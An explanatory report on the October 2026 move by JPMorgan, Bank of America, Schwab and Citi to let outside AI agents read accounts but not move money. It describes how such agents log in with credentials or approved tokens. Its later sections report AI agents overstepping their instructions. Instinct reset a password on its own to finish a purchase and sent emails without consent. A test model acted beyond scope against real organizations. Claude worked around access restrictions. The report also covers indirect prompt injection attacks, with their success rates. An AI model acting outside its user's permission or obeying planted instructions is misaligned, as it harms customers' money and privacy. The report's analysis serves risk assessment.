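# US banks' rule that outside AI agents may view accounts but not move money (October 2026)

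## How an outside AI agent reaches a bank account

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that carries out tasks for a user. It can not only explain an electricity bill, as a chatbot can, but also log in to the power company's website and submit the payment form. In October 2026 several of the largest US financial firms, including JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citi and the broker Charles Schwab, said that agents run by other companies may not move their customers' money, although software with the firm's approval may still read account data. Whether a bank can enforce this rule depends largely on whether the agent logs in with the customer's password or uses a connection that the bank has agreed to.

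### Muse and Instinct

Two consumer products set off the dispute. Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, announced the first, Muse, on 8 September 2026. Until then, most users of AI agents had been programmers, and Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) described Muse as one of the first agents that a major technology company had aimed at the mass market. The user chats with Muse as with a friend. Muse uses a virtual machine in Meta's cloud, in effect its own computer, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). It has a web browser there, and according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) it can fill out forms, book travel, negotiate a bill and keep working after the user closes the app.

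Muse has one feature for viewing a user's finances and another for making purchases. With the finance feature, a user can share balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage details through Plaid, a US company that links bank accounts to apps. On launch day, McGuirk (2026) explained in *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse* that the agent can then give advice on a budget, a debt or a forgotten subscription based on the user's actual finances. With the checkout feature, Muse can pay merchants through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, which generates a one-time card number so that the shop never sees the user's real one. Meta promises that Muse will check with the user before a purchase.

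Muse has the tools to pay bills through a bank's own website, although Meta did not advertise that use. It has a browser and can use passwords that a person types there. Meta also planned to support the password manager 1Password so that the agent could use its owner's existing logins.

Instinct, the other product, comes from Spear Street Technology, a San Francisco startup led by Noah Shinn, a former research scientist. It was invitation-only in autumn 2026 and has no app, so people text, phone or email it. Zeeb (2026), in *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)*, describes a cloud computer that stays on between messages and uses stored credentials to reach the user's services. Zeeb was writing for a rival assistant, Vellum, and had a reason to dwell on the risks, but much of the article draws on Instinct's own legal documents. The terms of service appoint Instinct as the user's agent, with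 authority to enter into binding transactions. Early users had it lower a cable bill and audit their subscriptions. One investor reported that when a website blocked a purchase, Instinct reset the password on its own and completed the order.

Instinct was already handling more than $1 billion in transactions a year, about half of it for travel, according to Huxiu's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese-language article based on an interview with Shinn. The article also described Instinct operating websites, reading verification codes and using bank cards to complete tasks. Instinct later gained read-only access to US bank accounts, again through Plaid. PYMNTS's *Plaid Powers Instinct AI Assistant’s Ability to Have Personalized Financial Conversations* (2026) reported this on 18 November, a month after the banks stated their rule.

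### Logging in as the customer

In credential sharing, a customer gives another party their bank username and password so that it can log in as the customer. In outline, the customer types the password into the agent's browser or saves it in the agent's storage, and the agent enters it on the bank's ordinary login page. If the bank sends a verification code, the agent can ask the customer for it or, if it has access to the customer's messages, read the code there and type it in. This does not always work. Zeeb notes that early testers of Instinct ran into two-factor checks and the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out.

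Once the login succeeds, the bank's computers open a session for the customer, and the agent can use it to do anything the customer could, including reading statements, adding a payee, sending a transfer and changing the address on file. The bank hasn't given the agent a separate permission that the bank could narrow or withdraw.

A bank may not know that an agent is using an account. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported from unnamed industry sources that many banks have trouble distinguishing a person from a bot and cannot tell whether a user is directing what an agent does in an account. In most of these cases the customer had willingly handed over the login, against bank guidelines that require people to sign in themselves. Some banks do block agents, however. JPMorgan told Fortune that it turns away agents using customers' credentials when it detects them, as Hong (2026) reported in *‘You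 don’t want rogue agents'*, and Schwab also blocks such logins. An agent's browser runs in a data center rather than on the customer's usual phone or laptop, which presumably helps banks detect it.

Some agents have their own safeguards. Muse keeps passwords in secure storage, where Meta says the agent can use them without seeing them, and a separate program called Sentinel must approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. These measures could well prevent a leaked password or an unintended purchase. But they are commitments between Meta and its user, and a bank cannot check them from its side of the login page, where an agent with safeguards looks much like one without them.

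### Connecting with the bank's approval

The alternative is an approved connection. The customer opens the app that will use the data and picks a bank from a list. The app sends the customer to the bank's own sign-in page. After signing in, the customer chooses which accounts to share, and the bank issues a token, a long string of characters that gives the app limited permission, for example to see the customer's balances and transactions and nothing else. The app presents the token each time it requests new data. It never holds the password, and the bank or the customer can cancel the token without changing the password.

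Banks already give budgeting apps such as Quicken read-only access, Mills notes, so the apps can see balances and transactions but cannot change anything or send money. Many early budgeting apps asked for the customer's bank password and copied the figures off the page, a form of credential sharing. Most apps connect through an intermediary such as Plaid instead of dealing with each bank separately. Plaid connects to more than 12,000 US financial institutions and apps, and runs a website where people can review the links they have made. Banks are still opening these channels. In the same month that its larger competitors were shutting agents out, TD Bank's US arm chose a data network named Akoya to connect it to financial apps, according to PYMNTS's *TD Bank Taps Akoya to Power Secure Open Banking API Access* (2026).

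A JPMorgan spokesperson said in Hong's report that the bank blocks agents that use customers' passwords but supports "secure, customer-authorized data sharing through open banking providers".

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a newer form of approved connection, is an open standard that lets AI models reach outside data and tools. A company that wants to give models access sets up an MCP server, which offers a list of tools the model can call, such as "get balance" or "list recent transactions". EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026), which describes a trial at the broker, explains that what an application can reach depends on what the connected system makes available. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, likes the arrangement for this reason. He told financial advisers that with an MCP server "we have control over that entire experience"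 (quoted in Cohen, *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*, 2026).

MCP can let an agent take actions as well as read data. The software company Replit (2025), for example, describes MCP servers that let its own agent act in outside tools. A bank could therefore publish a "pay bill" tool. On an approved connection, it could also allow some actions and refuse others, as the German bank Scalable Capital did in August 2026 when it opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The assistants could analyze a customer's portfolio, set up a savings plan and place trades, which the customer had to approve, but they could not make payments or withdraw money.

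### One electricity bill, two ways in

Suppose a customer tells an agent to check whether her bank account can cover a $140 electricity bill and, if so, to pay it.

With a customer's password, the agent logs in and reads her balance. It then opens bill payment, picks the power company from her saved payees, enters $140 and confirms. To the bank, this looks like a single visit by the customer. The balance and payment pages belong to the same session, and the bank cannot block the agent from making payments without blocking her too.

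With a read-only connection, the agent presents its token and the bank returns the balance. The token doesn't carry permission to make payments, so a payment request would fail even if the customer had told the agent to pay. The agent tells her that she has enough money, and she pays the bill herself.

If a bank recognized a password login as an agent's, it could enforce "view but not pay" by showing the balance and disabling payments, though it could just as easily refuse the login. A bank that can't recognize the agent can't do either, but it could require every customer to confirm each payment. That would burden all its customers, and a code sent by text or email would do little to stop an agent that reads the customer's messages. A fingerprint or face scan on the customer's own phone would be harder to get around, but it would require her to take part in a task she had tried to delegate.

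So in practice the banks restrict how agents log in. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said the bank blocks some credential-sharing services that let agents move money, and he called credential sharing insecure, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) describes the bar on moving money as including bill payments from customer accounts.

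The agent can also pay without using the bank's website. If the power company takes cards, the agent can pay by card on the company's site. Muse's one-time card numbers are meant for this sort of checkout. The card issuer sees a card purchase, and the agent never logs in to a bank, so the banks' rule against outside agents operating accounts does not stop it from spending money.

### What an account number gives away

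An agent could also get around the rule without a card, by paying with the customer's account number and the nine-digit routing number that identifies the bank. Both appear on every paper check. Many billers let customers pay by typing the two numbers into the biller's website. The biller's bank then requests the money through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries most routine transfers between US banks. If an agent typed in the numbers to pay a power bill, the customer's bank would receive a debit request from the power company much like any other, and would have no login to block.

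Much therefore depends on whether "account data" includes these numbers, which varies with the connection. American Banker's *OpenAI launches Plaid integration for ChatGPT Pro users* reported OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT, which also links to bank accounts through Plaid, can see balances, transactions, investments and liabilities but not full account numbers. The public description of Muse is less specific. McGuirk's list of what people can share ends with "and more", which doesn't make clear whether account numbers are included.

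Other uses of account linking can hardly work without full account numbers or a substitute for them. Bacudo (2026), in *Alkami expands Plaid tie-up for linked banking data*, describes banks using Plaid to let customers link accounts held elsewhere for transfers and bill payments. Plaid also sells a product, Transfer, that sends money over ACH and two faster networks, according to Contrary Research. A transfer has to identify the account at the other end. An assistant that only discusses someone's spending works almost as well without the full numbers.

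The view-only rule is a real barrier when a connection withholds the customer's account and routing numbers, as ChatGPT's does. If the connection shares them, the agent still has no permission to pay through the bank, but it has what it needs to start a payment elsewhere, and the bank must rely on whatever screening it does of incoming debits. Even a strict read-only connection can't fully prevent this, because the customer can read the numbers off a check and text them to the agent.

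### Two meanings of "rogue agent"

The phrase "rogue agent" comes up throughout the dispute, with two different meanings. One is an agent that the bank has not approved. When Wurster told the advisers that Schwab was keeping "rogue agents" from logging in on a client's behalf, he meant unauthorized logins, whatever the agent would do next. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, seems to have meant something similar. He said "You don't want rogue agents" right after saying that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent".

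At other times it means an agent that goes beyond its own user's instructions. In an early example, Instinct sent emails without the user's consent, as recorded in OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026). Mills's sources also described agents that appeared to act independently of customers' instructions. Hong's article places Dimon's remark beside news of agents that had gained unauthorized access to a public Medicare statistics service, so a reader could easily conclude that JPMorgan had detected something similar in its customers' accounts.

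An agent can be rogue because the bank hasn't approved it or because it disobeys its user, and one can be true without the other. An agent that logs in with a shared password and pays a $140 bill exactly as its owner asked has broken the bank's rules but obeyed its user. An agent on an approved connection with permission to trade could buy shares that nobody asked for and still have the firm's approval. Blocking logins stops the obedient bill-payer along with any agent that would have misbehaved, so a count of blocked logins shows how many unapproved agents the bank caught at login, but not how many of them would have disobeyed their users.

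## What each firm said and did

JPMorgan, Bank of America, Schwab and Citi all made their positions public within about a week in October 2026. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) treated them as one rule that lets outside agents see customer accounts but not move money on their own. Reports that Morgan Stanley was also blocking agents followed a few days later. "One rule" fairly describes what the first four firms said about payments, but it is less accurate for logins. The firms also differed on what would have to happen before they relaxed the rule.

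The dates below are when the firms made their statements. At least JPMorgan and Schwab were already blocking agents by then, but neither gave a start date in the remarks reporters quoted.

### JPMorgan Chase

Jamie Dimon spoke first, on JPMorgan's third-quarter earnings call on Tuesday 13 October. JPMorgan is the largest US bank, with $5.1 trillion in assets at the end of September. "We're not going to allow just any outside agent to come in," he said, because it was too risky for clients and for the bank. Cohen, citing CNBC's coverage of the call, reports that he gave Muse and Instinct as examples. He also warned that there could be thousands of rogue agents, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026).

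Dimon's sentence is narrower than the ban on outside agents that headlines described, because "just any" leaves room for an agent that JPMorgan has vetted. He added that the bank was building tools to protect customers, and Albu reports that JPMorgan will keep outside agents out of its systems until the tools are ready. Neither Albu nor Hong describes the tools, which could be software for recognizing agents or a channel through which an approved agent might connect. The difference matters to someone hoping to use Muse with a Chase account, since better recognition alone would only make the block more effective.

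A spokesperson told CNBC that the bank currently blocks external agents from acting on behalf of retail customers. That statement did not cover business clients. The bank's policy is to refuse password logins by agents, but its statement to Fortune covered only the agents it detects, and Barnum, the finance chief, spoke of blocking only some credential-sharing services. A spokesperson for Chase, the group's consumer bank, told Mills that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone, advice that would cover the remaining cases.

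JPMorgan treats reading data differently and supports sharing it through open banking providers, the intermediaries that connect apps to banks with the customer's permission. This policy appears to allow the kind of Plaid connection that Muse uses to read balances and transactions. Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could still offer financial help if more banks tightened their restrictions on agents.

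### Bank of America

Bank of America set out its position on CNBC the next day, 14 October. Albu attributes the remarks to the bank without naming the speaker. The bank said it was limiting AI agents' access to consumer deposits while it developed protocols for deciding who is ultimately liable when an AI authorizes a payment. It also said it believed a human should approve money leaving an account, and that it was working with agent providers to avoid cases where customers could not trace money an agent had moved. PYMNTS describes the bank as writing liability rules with the developers.

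The bank's wish for human approval could outlast its concern about liability. Banks and developers could settle liability by contract, or lawmakers could settle it for them, which would remove the bank's stated reason for the limit. That would not resolve its belief that a person should approve outgoing money. If the bank keeps that belief, an agent might one day fill in the $140 electricity payment from the earlier example, but the customer would still have to confirm it herself.

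In late October, Bank of America sent customers an email titled "Protecting your finances in the AI World", asking them not to share usernames and passwords with outside services, including AI agents that offer to act for them. *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Bryan Toporek posted the email on Bluesky and that a bank spokesperson confirmed to TechCrunch that it was genuine. In the same email, the bank celebrated its own investments in AI and told customers that they were responsible for whatever followed from sharing their credentials. Keverenge notes that this warning does not override federal protections against unauthorized transfers.

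On 19 October PYMNTS wrote that a customer who hands a login to an agent "now gets turned away" at all four firms, including Bank of America. In its email, as reported, Bank of America used softer language, saying it was "limiting" access and asking customers not to share their passwords. The two accounts could both be accurate if the bank turns away the agents it recognizes and expects to miss some. If it could reliably stop every agent at the login page, it would have less need to warn customers about what happens afterwards.

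### Charles Schwab

Rick Wurster, Schwab's chief executive, described his firm's policy in more detail than anyone else. He discussed it on Schwab's earnings call on 15 October (the date both Cohen and EconoTimes give) and again on 28 October at a Schwab conference for financial advisers in Boston. Schwab held $13.33 trillion in client assets at the end of September. Its customers come mainly to invest, so its policy has to cover trading, which the banks' reported statements don't mention.

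Schwab's login policy resembles JPMorgan's. The firm blocks unauthorized agents that try to sign in as a client, although Wurster said this did not happen often. He called such logins an unsafe way to reach Schwab. He also said Schwab wants "control over authentication and the experience", as quoted in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026). Good enough safeguards in another company's agent might resolve the safety concern, but a firm that wants control will prefer a connection it runs itself, and Schwab is building one.

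On the call, Wurster said that Schwab lets large language models connect to its systems so long as the firm is "controlling the experience". The connection uses the Model Context Protocol and is still a limited trial. In the first phase, traders can link one AI model, which EconoTimes doesn't name. Schwab verifies clients' identities and, Wurster said, controls when models may connect. The model cannot move money in the account. Schwab plans to extend the trial to more clients and models in the coming months.

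Schwab turns AI agents away at its login page but has approved a separate route for professionals. Many independent financial advisers use Schwab as a custodian, which means that Schwab holds the clients' investments and the adviser manages them. Schwab was the first custodian for such advisers to take part in Claude for Financial Advisors, a product from the AI company Anthropic, and has limited it to read-only access. Cohen reports that Schwab offers advisory firms a $4,800 credit toward Anthropic's enterprise plans, which require at least 20 seats and are reputed to have better security controls than Anthropic's other plans. The credit is meant to get smaller firms to sign up.

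Some clients can use software to trade as well as to view their accounts. Wurster said that there are already clients "trading through LLMs and APIs", and that this is growing. An API, or application programming interface, lets one piece of software send instructions to another, in this case orders to a broker. Because he grouped the two together, it is unclear how many of these clients let a model choose the trades and how many run their own trading programs. It is also unclear whether a client must approve each order, as customers of Scalable Capital must.

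Schwab's rule against moving money can still leave software with a good deal of power over a client's savings. A model with permission to trade but not to transfer can't send the savings to a stranger, but it can sell a sound investment at a bad moment and put the proceeds into a poor one, and the client could lose the money if that investment became worthless. Wurster said the firm barred moving money because "there is too much risk there to the client and to the firm". He presumably sees less risk in trading because the proceeds of a mistaken sale stay in the account, whereas a mistaken transfer may put the money out of reach.

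Robinhood, a rival broker, lets outside agents do more than Schwab does. It announced in May that investors could connect outside agents to their accounts. Those agents can trade shares and make credit card purchases without needing the customer to approve each transaction.

### Citi

Citi does not allow outside AI agents or assistants to log in to customer accounts or carry out transactions directly within its digital banking platforms. Citi says the policy is meant to safeguard customers' accounts and information. Customers can still grant certain open banking providers limited, read-only access. The Financial Times reported the policy, and Albu relayed it on 19 October, attributing it to the bank without naming an executive.

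Citi's policy is the clearest of the October policies because it addresses logins, data and transactions separately. It allows access only through "certain" providers, which means that Citi chooses which intermediaries may connect. An agent that relies on another provider may therefore be unable to read a customer's balance. The phrase "directly within" Citi's platforms leaves out payments that start elsewhere, such as a card payment on a biller's website.

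Albu mentions no condition under which Citi would lift its restriction. The bank may have one and simply not have announced it.

### Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo

The evidence for Morgan Stanley is thinner. On 22 October Mills, citing unnamed sources familiar with the decision, reported that the firm had begun blocking outside agents from its platforms. The next day Dunya News carried what appears to be a Reuters story in which one unnamed person familiar with the matter also said that Morgan Stanley had blocked outside agents. The second report may be independent confirmation, or both reporters may have spoken to the same person.

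A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Mills on the record that the firm had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". "Rogue" can mean either unapproved or disobedient, so the denial is ambiguous on its own. The person in the Dunya News story said that the firm had seen neither unauthorized nor rogue agents. If that is right, Morgan Stanley imposed its block as a precaution.

Neither account covers approved connections. Mills writes that most banks have authorized read-only access or are moving toward it, but that claim is about the industry and doesn't establish Morgan Stanley's policy. No one reported a separate rule on payments, though blocking agents from the platforms would also prevent them from making payments there.

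Wells Fargo's position is even less clear. Mills lists it among the banks "racing to contain agent risks" but does not include it with Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi as banks that are restricting agents. It may have had a policy in October that it did not disclose, or it may still have been working one out. The omission is not evidence that it was giving agents access.

### The policies compared

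| Firm | Who spoke, and when | Agents logging in | Reading account data | Moving money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | On the record: Dimon, 13 October; also Barnum and spokespeople | Blocks agents that it detects using customers' credentials | Supports customer-authorized sharing through open banking providers | Does not allow it; protective tools in development |
| Bank of America | On the record: CNBC interview, 14 October, speaker not named by Albu; customer email, late October | Limits access and asks customers not to share passwords; turns agents away, according to PYMNTS | Lets authorized connections read balances, according to PYMNTS | Does not allow it while liability is unsettled; wants a human to approve outgoing money |
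| Charles Schwab | On the record: Wurster, 15 and 28 October | Blocks unauthorized agents | Allows it through connections that Schwab controls; Claude for Financial Advisors is read-only | Does not allow it; some clients trade through language models and APIs |
| Citi | On the record: company policy, reported by 19 October, no named speaker | Does not allow it | Allows read-only access through certain open banking providers | Does not allow it within Citi's digital platforms |
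| Morgan Stanley | Anonymous sources, 22 October; a spokesperson commented only on rogue agents | Blocks agents, according to the anonymous sources | Not known | No separate rule known; the login block would prevent it on the firm's platforms |
| Wells Fargo | No statement of policy known from October | Not known | Not known | Not known |

### How far this is one position

As of October 2026, none of the four firms that spoke publicly lets an outside agent such as Muse send money out of an account on its own, even to pay a bill. All four still give approved software some way to read account data.

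The firms differ on what might lead them to let outside agents move money. Bank of America ties its limit to the legal and commercial question of who covers a wrong payment, so a deal with Meta on that question, with human approval added, could in principle be enough to end it. The same deal would do little for JPMorgan customers, because that bank is waiting for protective tools. Schwab's trial is due to expand to more clients and more models, but Wurster gave no sign that agents in it would be allowed to move money. Citi announced no plan for lifting its limit.

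Meta told Hong that it is developing a standard called Poppy, short for Personal Agent Protocol, with the customer service company Sierra. The standard is meant to make clear to a business when a personal agent is acting for a customer. Sierra says it covers how an agent identifies itself and gets the customer's permission. It might help banks tell bots from people, a problem Mills's sources complained of, but only if the agents choose to identify themselves. It would not answer Bank of America's question about liability.

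The banks may see the current rule as temporary. Several bank and industry executives told Mills that they need to find a middle ground because customers will want to use agents, but that the risks of being too permissive are too high for now. These executives spoke anonymously, and their remarks don't commit any firm to anything. Only Bank of America's and JPMorgan's public statements point to something that would have to be in place before the rule changes, and neither bank gave a date.

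### Coordination or a shared calendar

Four large competitors announced much the same restriction within days of each other, which raises the question of whether they planned it together. The answer matters because an agreement among competitors to shut out another company's product can be illegal under US antitrust law, while firms that reach the same decision independently generally break no law.

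No source shows that the firms coordinated. A simpler explanation for the timing is that large US financial companies report quarterly results at about the same time. JPMorgan, Citi and Wells Fargo all reported on 13 October (Sweet, 2026, *JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Wells Fargo post strong profits*), and Schwab's call came two days later. Muse had launched only five weeks earlier, and fear of it had sent Schwab's shares down more than 6% in a single session, according to Cohen. Executives facing analysts that week had good reason to address Muse, whatever their competitors did.

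The firms also shared a commercial worry. Albu reports that US lenders were telling regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. Shared interests like this can lead companies to adopt similar policies without communicating with each other.

Albu cites a person familiar with the discussions as saying that Wall Street executives had spoken to the Federal Reserve about how quickly customers were starting to let AI agents handle their transactions. Albu doesn't specify whether they approached the Fed together or separately. The Fed declined to comment, and regulators privately welcomed the restrictions. In September, a coalition of global banks had jointly warned that AI shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security, and that they were spreading faster than consumer protections and industry standards, as Revell (2026)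 reported in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*. Banks were therefore already willing to make a joint public statement about agents, but that statement dealt with shopping and did not announce a common policy on who may log in to a bank account.

In their October statements, made a day apart, Bank of America and JPMorgan gave different answers about when the rule should end. Firms that had coordinated their statements would probably have agreed on this, so the statements don't appear to have been written jointly.

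## The case for keeping payments closed to outside agents

Dimon called outside agents too risky for clients and for the bank, and Wurster said much the same about letting them move money. Bankers, consultants and security researchers have made parts of a fuller argument. A bank that receives a correct password can't tell whether the customer or an agent entered it, or whether an agent is doing what the customer asked. Agents make mistakes and strangers can trick them. A payment made this way is often hard to get back, whereas an agent that misreads a balance does little immediate damage. A bank should therefore let agents view accounts but allow only people to make payments until it can check more than a password.

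### What a correct password proves

Chris Ward, head of enterprise payments at the bank Truist, told a conference in June 2026 that he had recently built working agents in about ten minutes. He doubted that his own bank's systems would distinguish their activity from his. As American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* explained, software that uses the customer's phone, internet address and login looks to the bank like the customer.

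Other evidence suggests that banks do better than this. JPMorgan and Schwab block the agents they recognize, and in the story Dunya News carried, a person in the industry said that banks typically flag and block transactions by agents using a shared login. Both accounts can be true, because an agent running on the customer's own computer is harder to spot than one in a data center. Banks also cannot count the agents they miss.

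The claim that banks can't spot agents is too broad. It would also be an awkward basis for the rule, since a bank has to recognize an agent to block its payments.

The claim about instructions is harder to answer. Suppose the customer with the $140 electricity bill finds that her agent has paid $1,400. The bank may well have recognized the agent, but her request is in a chat that the bank can't read. The bank receives only a valid order to pay $1,400 to a company she has paid before. Its fraud software might flag the amount, but it would flag a genuine $1,400 bill too.

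### The four "know your agent" checks

Banks already have to verify who their customers are, under "know your customer" rules. On the same panel as Ward, Meena Athinathan, who leads banking at the consulting firm Cognizant, called for a "know your agent" counterpart. The bank would confirm that it has the right human, that the right agent is acting for that person, that the agent has permission to act, and that the customer meant it to do what it did.

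| Check | Shared password | Approved connection | Approved connection, with each payment confirmed in the bank's app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right human | Weak evidence: someone has the password | Yes: the customer signs in on the bank's own page | Yes |
| Right agent | No | Yes: the bank issues the token to a named app | Yes |
| Permission given | No: the bank has no record of what the customer allowed | Yes, within the limits of the token | Yes |
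| Action intended | No | No: a token covers a type of action, not this particular payment | Yes, if the customer reads what she confirms |

A shared password helps only with the first check, and it is poor evidence even there, because the customer has given away what was supposed to show she was present. She may have clearly allowed the agent to pay one bill, but the bank can't see that permission or hold the agent to it.

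An approved connection can satisfy three of the checks, so the argument so far is stronger against password logins than against payments by software. Ward pointed out that companies' treasury software can already send payments over a direct link to the bank, within set limits and with a record of what it does. He expects consumer agents to need similar permissions, with limits that the bank sets.

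### Mistakes that can be undone

How hard a payment is to undo depends partly on the payment method. A customer can dispute a card charge, and ACH has procedures for returning some mistaken or unauthorized debits. A wire or an instant transfer is usually final. The sending bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient may already have withdrawn it.

Whether a mistaken payment can be recovered depends partly on who receives it. If the agent overpays the power company, the company will probably refund the excess or credit it to the next bill. If the agent pays a scammer posing as the power company, the money may be gone within minutes. A misread balance costs nothing until someone acts on it, for example by paying a bill that overdraws the account.

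This part of the argument is therefore much stronger for an instant transfer to a new payee than for a $140 payment to a company the customer has paid for years, although the October rule covers both.

One objection is that reading an account does harm too. Statements show what a person earns, where she shops and which doctors she pays, and CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reported experts' warnings about oversharing with AI. A leak is in one respect worse than a bad payment, because a bank can refund money but can't make leaked information private again.

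Read-only access does not prevent such leaks, because they don't require permission to make payments. It limits only what the agent can do at the bank. Muse, for example, can read a user's balances through Plaid and also send email. PYMNTS's *Banks Are Racing Into AI Faster Than Security Can Follow* reports that in September, after 15 clean releases, a software package received an update containing a hidden instruction. The instruction sent an outside address a copy of every email that an AI agent sent.

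A view-only rule protects customers' money much better than their privacy, which is a good reason to limit what an agent can read. The banks can fairly defend allowing some reading by arguing that customers control what a token shares and that budgeting apps have held the same data for years.

### How a stranger's text can mislead an agent

A language model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text. It has no fully reliable way to distinguish its user's instructions from text a stranger has written to look like them. An attacker can exploit this by placing instructions in a web page, document or email that an agent is likely to read, a technique security researchers call indirect prompt injection. If the attack works, an agent that opens an email to find a bill might pay the wrong person.

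An attacker can mislead an agent without knowing the customer's password or name. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of one email that is sent to a thousand inboxes and can mislead every agent that summarizes it. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to the technology site The Decoder.

People also fall for scams. US consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to a Federal Trade Commission figure cited by American Banker. But by planting an instruction, a scammer can trick a customer's agent without having to deceive the customer herself, as he would with a fake invoice, and can do so while she is asleep.

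### How often the tricks work

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people tried to mislead agents built on 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it. Of more than 271,000 attempts, 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Every model failed sometimes, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The contestants could see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker usually cannot.

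The security company Gray Swan worked with British and American government institutes and with AI developers to turn attacks from such contests into a standard test. The test has 37 scenarios, in which an agent doing a realistic task encounters text meant to make it do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making a payment the user did not intend. For the test, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models.

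According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded against the model 0.1% of the time on the first try and 1.0% within 15 tries. Against the best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, an attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time within 15 tries, and against most others between 24% and 53%.

Attackers' success varied by type of task. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through the screen, much as an agent does on a bank's website, attackers misled it within 15 tries in 4.1% of cases. When it called tools, as it would over the Model Context Protocol, the figure was 0.0%. These results cover one model on one test, but they suggest that an approved connection could be safer than a password login, even if the bank allowed payments through it.

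Anthropic also reported harder or more specialized tests of the same model. The safeguards in the last column include software that checks incoming text for planted instructions. In the browser test, they also include a second program that can block a dangerous action.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Design | Without these safeguards | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer through the screen | 14 scenarios, 200 tries each, by attack software that had practiced on them | 0.07% of tries; 2 of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of tries; 2 of 14 scenarios |
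| Browsing the web | 110 scenarios, 10 tries each, with attacks first developed against an older Claude model | 2.64% of tries; 10 of 110 scenarios | No successes |
| Writing software | 40 scenarios, 200 tries each, by a stronger version of the attack software | 56.87% of tries; 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80% of tries; 36 of 40 scenarios |

The browser test is the closest to paying a bill online, and its result with safeguards is very good, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero. The 110 scenarios were not a random sample of real attacks. Even if they had been, a result with no failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

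The coding test is much less like banking, but it shows how much the results depend on the attacker. An earlier version of the attack software had succeeded in only 9.26% of tries on the same 40 scenarios. All the stronger version's successes came after a safety filter had handed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This should not reassure users, because Anthropic's products make the same handover. A harder set of attacks can also raise a model's failure rate. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 failed 2.0% of the time within 15 tries on Gray Swan's standard test. In the September report, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rate was 4.8%.

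The models are improving quickly, however. VentureBeat reported in March that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer through the screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. In June it reported a rate of about 31% before safeguards for a browser agent built on Opus 4.8. The tests have changed since, so the comparison with Fable 5.1 is rough, but those changes probably don't explain such a large difference. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, so the September figures are already one release behind.

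A bank can't assume that all powerful new models are equally hard to mislead. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks, in 41,824 attack runs, and found that greater capability did not by itself make a model more robust. Dziemian and colleagues likewise found that a model's family and training affected its robustness more than its capability did. The agents in *INFUSE* rarely refused a planted instruction outright, so a customer might get no sign that anyone had tried to mislead the agent.

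These differences make the authentication problem worse. With approved connections, a bank could admit only the agents that do well in tests. If it accepts password logins, it may not know which agent has logged in, so it has to plan for the worst one its customers might use. One bank executive told Mills about struggling to tell agents apart.

These results measure how often an agent follows a planted instruction after encountering one, not how often it would encounter one while paying bills, so they don't give a rate of wrong payments. If 1 payment in 1,000 exposed an agent to an attack and 1% of attacks worked, attackers would divert 1 payment in 100,000. The results also combine wrong payments with other kinds of harm, and they come from models in the testers' own setups, not from Muse or Instinct.

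### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can also overstep without anyone misleading it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). But the institute had told the model to hack something, had deliberately connected it to the internet and was running it without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the result is weak evidence of how often an agent would overstep when asked to pay an electricity bill.

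A much larger search, reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), found very few serious cases. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records of its models' activity, mostly from tests and training, and reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found four break-ins to outside systems, all of which it already knew about, and nothing else as severe. Four in 481 million can't be used as an error rate for payments either, because most of the records showed no sign that the model could reach the internet, and Anthropic was looking for break-ins rather than payment errors such as paying a bill twice.

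The milder cases are closer to banking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. But an online payment is also a form on a real website, and the banks fear that an agent will submit one when it shouldn't.

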